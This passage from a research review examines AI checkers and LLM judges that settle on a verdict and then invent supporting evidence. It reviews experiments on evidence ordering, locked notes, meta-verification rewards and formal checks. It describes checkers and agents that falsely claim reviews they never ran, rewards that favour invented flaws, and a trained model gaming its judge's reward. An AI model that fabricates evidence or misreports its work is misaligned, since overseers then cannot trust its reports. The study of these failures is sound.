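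Training incentives offer another explanation, which Smyth and colleagues also suggested. In an OpenAI comparison recounted in Hetzscholdt's essay, the older o4-mini declined only 1% of a set of factual questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They answered 24% and 22% correctly, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead despite nearly three times as many errors. If training uses a similar measure, a checker that reports a check it never made may score higher than one that admits it could not open the file.

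OpenAI found that o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so produced both more accurate claims and more false ones. A bug-finding model with the same tendency would report more real faults and more faults that don't exist. A count of its false reports would be hard to interpret without the number of real faults it found.

### Bug reports to the curl project

The best-known complaints about AI-written fault reports come from the curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for transferring data and paid rewards for reports of security bugs. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how worthless AI-written reports were exhausting the people who had to read them.

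According to LWN, Stenberg first required people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people did not work well because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended its rewards in January 2026 because it was receiving too many bad reports.

These complaints show that false reports can overwhelm a project, but not how often an AI checker invents a fault. Maintainers see only what people choose to submit, and the reward gave people a reason to submit weak findings and label them critical. Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The same kind of tool can therefore produce useful reports when someone verifies the findings before sending them.

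A person who asks a model to find a vulnerability that will earn a reward has in effect given the model a verdict and asked it for evidence. This would be conclusion-first reasoning, and it may explain some of the false reports. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same code with two different instructions, either to find the vulnerability or to decide whether there is one, and counting the invented vulnerabilities in each set of reports.

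## Controlled tests of putting evidence before the verdict

Controlled experiments can show whether an early verdict led a checker to invent its reasons, which audits cannot do. Researchers have tried reversing the order of the verdict and reasons in the written answer, locking the evidence before scoring, and hiding a draft or claim while the checker looks for evidence. Most of these experiments measured accuracy or consistency, and few counted how often the checker invented support.

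### Verdict first or reasons first

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) compared the two orders in fact-checking. It used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real claims, each with evidence in the form of questions and answers. Each model had to label a claim "supported" or "refuted" and justify the label.

| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, reasons first |
|---|---|---|
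| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The order made little difference. The largest gap, 2.8 points, amounts to 14 claims, and each figure comes from a single run.

Two of the three comparisons are also weaker tests than they appear. Qwen3 ran in its extended thinking mode, so it could reason at length before it wrote either part of the answer. LLaMA may simply have been too weak for the order to matter. In a later test, LLaDA got 17.2% of supported claims, 73.4% of refuted claims and 57.3% of all claims right. If s is the share of supported claims, then

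17.2s + 73.4(1 − s) = 57.3,

which gives s ≈ 0.29. If the whole collection has the same mix, a program that always answered "refuted" would score about 71%, roughly what LLaMA achieved in either order. The order did matter for some models in Mahmud's circuit reviews, where several became more accurate when they gave the reason first.

LLaDA is a diffusion language model, so it does not have to write from left to right. It starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each step it fills in the blank it is most confident about, wherever that is in the answer, based on what it has already filled in. Devasier calls this "unmasking" a token. An instruction to give reasons first therefore controls where the verdict appears, but not when the model produces it. In both layouts, LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards.

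In the reasons-first version, the reasons appear to lead to the verdict, but LLaDA filled in the verdict first. It already had the claim and all the evidence as input, so theverdict may still have been based on the evidence.

### Making the verdict wait

Devasier next prevented LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had completed a set share of its 64-token answer.

| Share completed before the verdict | Accuracy |
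|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

Waiting for the first quarter of the tokens did not reduce accuracy, probably because those tokens mostly contain the answer's formatting. After that, accuracy fell steadily. The model often favoured the right verdict at first, then reversed it as the justification grew longer. Devasier attributes this to small errors in the justification that gradually outweighed the correct initial judgment.

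At the longest delay, accuracy was close to the 71% the model would have scored by always answering "refuted". Devasier suspects that training made the model tend to doubt any claim that someone is checking, and that tendency may explain the result here. Separate figures for supported and refuted claims would show whether it does, but the published results for the delay do not include them.

The result suggests a drawback of evidence-first checking, because a verdict that has to rest on written evidence gets worse when the model writes bad evidence. But the experiment does not show that checkers in general should answer first. LLaDA had room for only about 48 tokens of justification, the delay made it work in an order it does not normally choose, and the experiment withheld no information from it.

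### Fixing a wrong verdict in advance

In another test, Devasier put the wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write the justification around it. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then classified the justifications. In 44% of cases, LLaDA's justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. The other 56% had errors of logic (37% of all cases), facts not in the evidence (13%) or other problems (6%).

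One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but contained no dates. With "refuted" already in place, LLaDA generated a justification that called the date wrong and gave an invented confirmation date of September 26. Another claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the territory had never been on the Security Council's agenda. With "supported" already in place, LLaDA generated a justification that wrongly inferred from the territory's absence from the agenda that it had been removed.

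This comes close to the test that claim (c) needs, since it changes the verdict while keeping the material the same. But it lacks a comparison. LLaDA presumably also invents some facts when it chooses its own verdict, or when someone fixes the right one in place. Without these rates, we cannot tell how much of the 13% the wrong verdict caused. The sorting is also uncertain, because Devasier read about 50 justifications to define the categories but did not report how often a human agreed with the model that applied them.

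LLaDA used bad logic almost three times as often as invented facts. But in the steering experiments by Cox and colleagues, more than three-quarters of the sampled reasoning contained a false premise. Those models usually had no evidence to work from, and strong steering may have made them incoherent. When a checker has evidence, misusing it may be easier than inventing more.

Devasier then gave the justifications back to LLaDA, hid words such as "true" and "refuted", and had it fill in only the verdict. LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by people. Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the quality of the justification. The comparison is imperfect because 44% of LLaDA's own justifications supported the right answer, while the human ones were written to explain it. Hiding the words also removed more clues from supporting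 justifications than from refuting ones, which often kept words such as "hoax". Still, the test shows that a model can settle on a verdict early and then abandon it after reading a bad argument.

### Judges that give no reasons

*CLEV* (2025) tested a judge that marked answers to factual questions as true or false, with and without an explanation before the verdict. When the judge explained first, its agreement with human markers was 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Without explanations, agreement was 0.72, and 13% of the verdicts changed when the judge evaluated the same answers again.

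Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made a similar comparison with a wider range of judges. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare every pair in both orders. A consistent judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first, and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On an easier set, with answers from models of very different ability, judges generally became less consistent without explanations. On a harder set, with all six answers from one model, the effect depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models held steady or improved slightly.

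Across 13 judges, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers, so consistency is some evidence of accuracy. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but would never identify the better answer.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of putting evidence before the verdict, because a judge that explains first also has more text in which to work out the answer. They suggest that writing something before the verdict helps weaker judges, but not that the writing contains real evidence.

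An immediate verdict seems least trustworthy when the judge is undecided. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared two ways of getting a verdict from small open-weight models judging which of two responses was better. One took the verdict from the first token by comparing the probabilities of the two permitted labels, even if the model was more likely to start with another word. The other let the model write first and then looked for a verdict in the text.

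The researchers compared the two procedures on 924 pairs, all from Qwen3 models, in which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. When they swapped the two responses, the first-token verdict stayed with the same position, nearly always the first, and so switched to the other response in 89.7% of pairs. When the judge wrote something before giving its verdict, the verdict switched responses in this way in 47.5% of pairs.

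A judge that guessed at random would stay with the same position half the time. Writing therefore stopped the judges from automatically picking the first response, but did not give them a reliable opinion. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions. If the judges had explained their first-token verdicts, they would have been defending choices that depended almost entirely on the layout. Villuri and colleagues did not examine explanations, so how much the judges would have invented is unknown. In up to 5.5% of pairs, judges that opened with a verdict then argued for the other response.

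A prompt can also call for evidence first without letting the judge write any down. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used an "evidence-first" prompt that told judges to check factual support internally and then answer with a single letter. That answer leaves no record of the check, so a reader cannot tell whether it happened.

### Locking notes before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues tested a stricter remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. Each judge compared two summaries for each of 1,000 documents. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

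The five conditions were the ones described earlier: no labels, true labels, swapped labels, a meaningless badge, and swapped labels followed by true ones. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that copies sentences from the document. These labels were only partly accurate, since a language model had written both summaries in these pairs.

Under Proof-Before-Preference, the judge works in three steps:

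1. Lock. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and supports every note with a passage from the document or the summaries. It gives no verdict and cannot edit the notes later.
2. Score. It gives each summary 0 to 5 points on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. Rank. It adds up the points and names the summary with the higher total, with one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

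If one summary gets 4, 4, 3 and 5 points and the other gets 4, 3, 4 and 5, both total 16 and the verdict is a tie.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with a baseline prompt, which asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and with a "structured" prompt that also named the four criteria. After the judges saw the swapped labels and then the true ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the baseline prompt and 76% to 82% under the structured prompt. With locked notes, they changed only 5% to 22%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a gap this large in 1,000 comparisons is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its cause is harder to establish.

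Withholding the labels cannot be the explanation, because the printed prompt for the locked notes includes them. The judge sees who supposedly wrote each summary before it writes its first note, like a fingerprint examiner who marks the crime-scene print with the suspect's print alongside. It is also unclear how firmly the notes were locked. Tapwal and colleagues describe separate turns, but their printed template combines the instructions for notes, scores and verdict in one text.

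The structured prompt is also a poor test of reasoning first. Its printed output format puts the verdict before the explanation, as the baseline's does, even though the prompt is described as making the judge reason through the criteria before deciding. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about judges that write their reasons first.

### Ties and changed verdicts

Ties may explain much of the advantage of locking. With the swapped labels, judges with locked notes called 82% to 92% of the pairs ties, compared with 7% to 21% under the structured prompt and none under the baseline prompt, which also allowed ties. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, so the judges with locked notes did better. But a judge that declared a tie whenever possible would also appear unaffected by the labels.

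Researchers could rule this out by showing pairs of summaries to judges with locked notes, where one summary is clearly better but the labels favour the worse one. Tapwal and colleagues did compare language-model summaries with those of the older programs. The judges chose the language model's summary at least 97% of the time, but the published results do not identify which prompt the judges used.

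The scoring could also produce ties without the locked notes. If a judge uses whole numbers, two nearly identical summaries will often get the same total. Having judges score the summaries on the same scale without writing notes first would show how much the notes add.

The baseline figures are also a problem, because the table compares the judges' verdicts when they saw only one set of labels with the share of verdicts they changed when they saw the true labels after the swapped ones.

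| Judge, baseline prompt | Chose summary 1 with swapped labels | Chose summary 1 with true labels | Most verdicts that could differ | Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 80% | 100% | 20% | 85% |
| Llama | 76% | 86% | 38% | 78% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen | 75% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Zephyr | 100% | 100% | 0% | 82% |

I calculated the fourth column myself, assuming that the true labels have the same effect after the swapped ones as they have alone. Mistral, for example, chose summary 1 every time with either set of labels. On that assumption, going from one set to the other should have changed none of its verdicts, but 76% of them changed.

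Something other than the labels' content must have changed these verdicts, unless the last test used different pairs. A small model may switch simply because someone has corrected the information and asked again. The researchers could have tested this by repeating the question without new labels. In the same table, most judges still preferred summary 1 after the researchers swapped the labels, so they may not have been following the labels at all.

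Locking did better on a test without labels. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt and 9 to 14 under the structured one. With locked notes, the rise was at most 2 points. Frequent ties could again explain part of this difference.

None of these figures counts invented evidence. The closest measure compares explanations of the same verdict with and without the misleading labels. The researchers turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the distance

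d = (1 − cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81, which implies a cosine between −0.5 and −0.62. Two short explanations of the same comparison would very rarely point in such opposite directions, so this result may contain an error. Even a correct value would show only that the explanation had changed, and an explanation can change a great deal while citing only real passages.

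The locked notes had to quote or refer to passages, so invented evidence would have been easy to count. A program could have searched the document and the summaries for every quotation and counted those that were missing. Judges without locking could have supplied quotations for comparison. Tapwal and colleagues report no such count, so their study supports locking as a way to make verdicts steadier but does not show whether it makes the evidence more accurate.

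### Hiding the draft from the checker

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) proposed an early test of withholding, in which a model checks its own work. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. For example, if a user asks for politicians born in New York and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, the model writes a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

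In one version, the model answered the check questions with its draft still in view. In another, it answered them in a separate prompt that contained the questions but not the draft, so it could not simply copy its earlier mistake. On questions that asked for lists of people, the results with the Llama 65B model were:

| Procedure | Wrong names per list | Right names per list |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 2.95 | 0.59 |
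| Check questions answered with the draft in view | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Check questions answered without the draft | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Asking the questions produced most of the improvement. Hiding the draft then removed about a third of the remaining wrong names and few correct ones. The versions also divided the work between prompts differently, so the last step did not isolate the effect of hiding the draft.

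This is better evidence for withholding than anything in the locking experiment, but the errors were wrong names in an answer rather than evidence invented to defend a verdict. The model also answered the check questions from memory, so it could have invented a birthplace as easily as it had invented the original answer.

Some LLM judges follow part of this procedure. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces the default instructions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' responses. The instructions require the judge to write its own answer before judging either response. But the judge has already received both responses, so it may copy a mistake from one and then count the match in that response's favour. Asking for the judge's answer in a separate call, before it receives the responses, would prevent this.

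A judge can also fix its standards in advance. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers. Its preferences reversed 16.1% less often when the answers swapped places, and contradictions across the full set of answers fell by 11.0%. The judge could no longer change its criteria to suit an answer it favored. The criteria could still be bad, though, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether the judge applied them honestly.

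*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) collects explanations of why a document seems to be the work of a person or an AI. A Claude Opus 5.5 judge receives two explanations of the same document and groups the pieces of evidence that make the same point. At this stage, the judge is not shown either explanation's verdict or which verdict each piece of evidence is meant to support, so knowing that the verdicts agree cannot affect how it groups the evidence. This is close to the forensic order, although the judge decides only whether two pieces of evidence are alike, not whether they are true.

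### Searching before judging

A judge that relies on memory may have no real evidence to cite, so one remedy is to search for evidence before the verdict. SAFE, a 2024 system, has a model search the web to check the individual facts in a long answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had the judge search only when it was unsure.

The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge decide again. The system then uses a second threshold to either accept the new verdict or leave the case for a person.

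Like the neutral question about when the bridge opened, the search is based only on the question, not the answer under review. But the judge still sees the proposed answer when it reads the results, so it may give more weight to a passage that seems to agree with that answer.

The researchers set the thresholds using questions whose answers they knew. For each pair of thresholds, they counted how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of those would be wrong, then calculated a cautious upper bound on the true error rate. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts were wrong, for instance, the 95% upper bound would be about 16%, which would meet a 20% error limit but not a 15% one. The mathematical guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, and trying many pairs weakens it. They therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for this. In all their tests, the average error rate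 stayed at or below the chosen limit.

Searching let the judges decide many more cases. With a 20% limit on errors, a Qwen3-8B judge could decide 7% of cases in one question set from memory alone, and 82% when it could also search. A Llama judge's share rose from 40% to 85% on another set, but only from 2% to 27% when a much larger model had written the answers. In 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain.

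Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches for two sets of questions about three months later, and many of the pages they got were different. The error rates still stayed below the limits, so the method did not depend on one particular set of results.

These error rates count only wrong verdicts. The judges also wrote brief explanations, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations matched the pages. A judge might reach the right verdict from a real page and still quote a sentence that is not on it. Since the system has the text of every search result it gave the judge, a program could find invented quotations by searching that text. A misleading paraphrase would be harder to catch, because someone would have to compare its meaning with the page.

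## Checking the reasons separately from the verdict

Putting evidence first is meant to stop a checker from inventing support. The main alternative is to let the checker reason in any order and then test the evidence it gives. Shao and colleagues call this meta-verification, a second check of whether the cited flaws exist and whether they justify the verdict. This check does not depend on the order of reasoning, because whenever the checker settled on its verdict, a flaw it invented will not be in the proof.

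### Making invented flaws unprofitable

Shao and colleagues' first reward ignored whether the flaws that their proof checker cited were real. To close this gap, they trained a second model, the meta-verifier. Mathematicians rated a set of the checker's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings from the problem, the proof and the analysis. The developers then trained the checker again with the reward

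R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format rewards the right format, R_score is still 1 minus the error in the score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the reward is a product, a rating of 0 for the reasons wipes out the reward for a correct score.

The rating is 0 if all the flaws the checker cites are invalid, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the cited flaws are valid, or the checker cites none, the rating is 1, but it drops to 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score does not fit the flaws.

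Suppose a proof divides by a number that may be zero, and the experts score it 0. Two checkers also score it 0, but one cites the division and the other cites a sign error that isn't in the proof. Both checkers earn 1 under the first rule, but the second rule gives 1 to the checker that cited the division and 0 to the other, provided the meta-verifier is right. The first two rows of the table show these checkers, and the remaining rows apply the same rules to other cases.

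| Experts' score | Checker's score | Checker's reasons | Reward, first rule | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A real flaw | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | An invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | One real flaw and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | An invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | No flaws, plus a false claim to have checked a step | 1 | 1 |

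Under the first rule, a checker that could not find the minor error in a proof got the most reward by inventing one. With meta-verification, it gets more reward by approving the proof than by inventing an error, so the new rule could make checkers more lenient.

The last row shows a gap in the method. Shao and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier to ignore anything favourable that the checker writes about a proof, and to accept a report of no flaws even when the proof has obvious ones. A checker that approves a fatally flawed proof still gets no reward, because its score is wrong. But when the proof is valid, the checker loses no reward for inventing a check. The reward therefore does little to discourage false claims of a complete review, like those that Smyth and colleagues found in AI agents.

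The developers did address a related problem in the model that writes the proofs. When it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A failed proof therefore scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes the flaws and 0 if it claims the proof is correct.

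### Did the reasons get better?

On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. At an average of 0.85, between 15% and 30% of the analyses lost marks, depending on whether each lost a whole point or half a point. At 0.96, between 4% and 8% did.

However, the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings. If it accepts one kind of invented flaw as real 30% of the time, that kind receives an average reward of 0.3 while other invented flaws receive nothing, so training may teach the checker to produce more of that kind. The ratings would then rise as the invented flaws became more convincing to the meta-verifier. A checker could also raise its rating by citing only the flaws it is most certain of, because the rating does not count missed flaws. Having mathematicians rate the checker's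 output from before and after training would provide much stronger evidence.

Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a cited flaw is easier than finding one, and they relied on this to label new proofs. The checker analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a flaw. The proof received the lowest score from these analyses if the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave that score. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

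### Later uses and tests

Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier the experts' notes on each proof, so it did not have to recognise real flaws on its own. They trained one checker on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. On 94 proofs not used in training, the first rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, while the second rejected 72.1% and also accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The difference on invalid proofs was fewer than five proofs. The comparison scored only verdicts, so it does not show whether the second checker invented fewer flaws.

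In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured LLM judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. They trained judges to pick the better of two responses, rewarding one version for every correct choice and the other for a correct choice only if its rationale also matched a reference explanation. They then counted how many correct choices came with a rationale that missed the reference's main point. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge on one test set, the share was 40.0% before training, 46.9% after training on choices alone and 29.2% after training on both.

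Rewarding the rationale lowered the share for both sizes of judge on all three test sets. Training on choices alone clearly raised it for the larger judge but changed it by about two points or less for the smaller one. This is better evidence than DeepSeek's in one respect, because GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward and a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, did the final scoring. But Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, and for two of the three test sets it was first told which response was better, so those explanations may themselves be post-hoc rationalisations.

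A judge's reason can also differ from the reference reason without being fabricated. In Lai and colleagues' example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge prefers the first response for its bulleted list, while the reference reason for preferring it is its empathy. The response does contain a bulleted list, so the judge's reason is poor but not fabricated.

A judge's poor reasons can do harm when another model is trained on its choices. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that chose correctly about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on one test set. The first judge's reasons missed the reference's point in 59.0% of its correct choices, and the second's did in 40.0%. A model trained on the first judge's choices earned steadily more reward while its actual performance collapsed, but a model trained on the second judge's choices kept improving. Two judges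 are too few to establish that the reasons caused this difference.

Other developers have adopted meta-verification without testing it separately. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the reward to models that check images. It compares two kinds of evidence to be rated, written explanations and boxes drawn around the supposed fault. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics on 414,890 examples, including 52,016 meta-verifications. In a separate round of reinforcement learning, they followed DeepSeek's reward but dropped the part for honest self-assessment. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Nobody ran it without the meta-verification examples, so the result doesn't show whether they helped.

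### Checks that leave less to judgment

A program can check some evidence without relying on a model's judgment. For example, it can quickly search the source to see whether a quotation appears there. Each check of this kind catches only some fabrications.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the source for each quotation | Made-up quotations | A real quotation with an invented meaning |
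| Compare each cited theorem with the original | Theorems that do not exist or say something else | A real theorem used where its conditions fail |
| Run the claimed test again | Results that do not occur | A test that the checker never ran but whose result it guessed |
| Read a log of the checker's actions | Files it never opened and tests it never ran | Careless reading of a file it did open |
| Translate the reasons into formal logic | Conclusions that do not follow from the stated facts | Invented facts |
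| Write a formal proof | Any invalid step in the formal version | A formal statement that differs from the original claim |

In the bridge example, a quick search would show that the mayor's remark was invented. But a checker can also quote a real passage and invent a problem with it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had GPT-5.5 review 16 attempted proofs of research problems and quote each passage it objected to. In a single run of their method, about 23% of the model's objections matched no error the human referees had reported.

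Citations need a second step, because a real paper may not contain the theorem a checker attributes to it. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first compare each result that a proof cites with the statement in the original paper, and then three GPT-5.5 judges vote on the proof. One of the researchers reviewed ten of the accepted proofs and found them all correct, which is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. DeepSeek's scoring rules avoid the problem by giving no credit for a cited result unless the solution also proves it. That suits competition problems but would hardly work for research papers.

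If a checker reports that a certain input crashes a program, a developer can try that input. The checker also has to report the settings, because a developer who uses different ones may fail to reproduce a real crash. If the program does crash, that shows the bug is real, but it doesn't show that the checker ran the test.

### Turning reasons into logic

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) translated a model's explanations of code into statements that a logic program can process. They distinguished whether the code supports the model's claims from whether those claims support its conclusion, and tested only the second.

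Suppose a program sets d to 2 and passes it to a function that should receive only zeros. If the model correctly gives d as 2, the logic program finds the code unsafe. But if the model gives d as 0, the logic program finds the code safe, and the reasoning passes because the conclusion follows from the invented fact. Hu and colleagues' VERA, by contrast, compares some of a model's claims with the code itself.

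Sistla and colleagues applied their method to 100 explanations of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. People judged 88 of the explanations valid. The method confirmed 18 of those 88, or 36 when the researchers repeated the translation five times and combined the results. Those 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. The method confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations. A confirmation was therefore evidence that an explanation was valid, but the lack of one was little reason to think it invalid, mainly because the translating model often left out facts that the explanation contained.

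On a second task, the model had to decide whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The method caught six of its eight wrong answers. In one example of this kind of mistake, the model assumed from common programming conventions that the functions has_value and IsEmpty were exact opposites, without having seen what either one did.

### Formal proofs and smaller steps

Formal proof is the strongest check, because in a language such as Lean a program verifies every step and an invalid proof cannot pass. A checker that approves a theorem and supplies a formal proof of it has given good evidence, whatever else is in its rationale. A checker that rejects a proof could formally prove that one of the steps is false. Failing to formalise a step is not evidence of a flaw, since the translation may be bad or Lean may not yet have the definitions it needs.

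The formal statement also has to mean the same as the original. If its assumptions can never all hold, it is trivially true and its proof is worthless. For 221 of their 398 problems, Yang and colleagues produced formal statements that compiled and passed further checks by two models. One check translated the statement back into ordinary language and compared it with the original, and the other looked for trivial versions. The assurance therefore depends partly on models' judgment.

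Barkallah and colleagues write that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. This is changing fast, and by September 2026 Yang and colleagues could cite Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. For proofs that nobody has formalised, Barkallah and colleagues propose a compromise. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, and then checks each module separately.

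In one olympiad solution, an early result established only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which does not follow, since 1 and −2 could both belong. The model detected the mismatch when the two statements appeared side by side in one module. Across 200 AI-written competition proofs, with eight runs each, the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than a judge that read the whole solution at once. Both found roughly 90% of the faulty steps. However, the model may introduce new errors when it rewrites a solution.

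*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found a similar benefit on 21 proofs. Three ordinary checking procedures invented gaps in valid proofs or flagged standard notation. An agent that checked step by step found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. At least one of its three wrong rejections came from applying a definition exactly as written, not from inventing a gap; the human expert had relied on an unstated convention. With so few proofs, these rates are rough.

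### Reasons that are true but selective

The weakest second check tests only whether the reasons fit the verdict. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators read rationales that judges had written for wrong verdicts. They could work out the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales, and only 2% pointed to the correct verdict. Wrong verdicts like these would therefore pass the check almost as often as we would hope right ones do.

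Testing each piece of evidence is better, but it cannot show what the checker left out. Suppose the article about the bridge also says that trams had been crossing it since it opened in 1932. A checker could still quote the sentence about the first cars in June 1934 and call the claim refuted. The quotation is real, so a search of the article would find it. To catch the omission, the second checker has to read the whole article and look for evidence against the verdict, which is almost the same as checking the claim again.

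A reference explanation can help. In Lai and colleagues' training, a judge loses its reward if it misses the main point. But someone must already know the right reasons, and a judge that gives a different, equally good reason may also lose its reward. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it minor in practice, because strong models' rationales rarely missed the reference.

This kind of check cannot detect a rationale that is accurate but post-hoc. Examples are the rationale from the checker that followed the editor's note and Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its two loan decisions. Finding such cases still requires changing the cue.

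### When the second checker makes the same mistake

A second model may accept an invented flaw for the same reason the first one produced it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the strongest models' rationales agreed with human ones less than 40% of the time. In Lai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro missed the reference's point in at most 5.6% of its correct choices, fewer than any other model. But Gemini had written those references and did the scoring, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself. The studies measured agreement differently, but the gap between their results is a reason to prefer human references where they exist.

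The olympiad results include a small example of different graders making the same error. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the Nemotron system's proofs. Both these models and the system's own checkers put the total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot", though a two-point difference across two proofs is modest evidence of one.

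A separate test on 300 proofs measured how much a second checker helps. One version of Nemotron accepted eight proofs that the outside jury considered wrong, and a second version rejected six of them. On its own, the second version accepted 12.4% of all the wrong proofs, so if its errors had been independent of the first version's, it would have accepted about one of the eight instead of two. The second check was useful, but it also raised the share of correct proofs rejected from 69.1% to 81.3%.

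One of the two wrong proofs that got through had only a minor fault. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Three versions of Nemotron judged it eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times, while the outside jury gave it 0.
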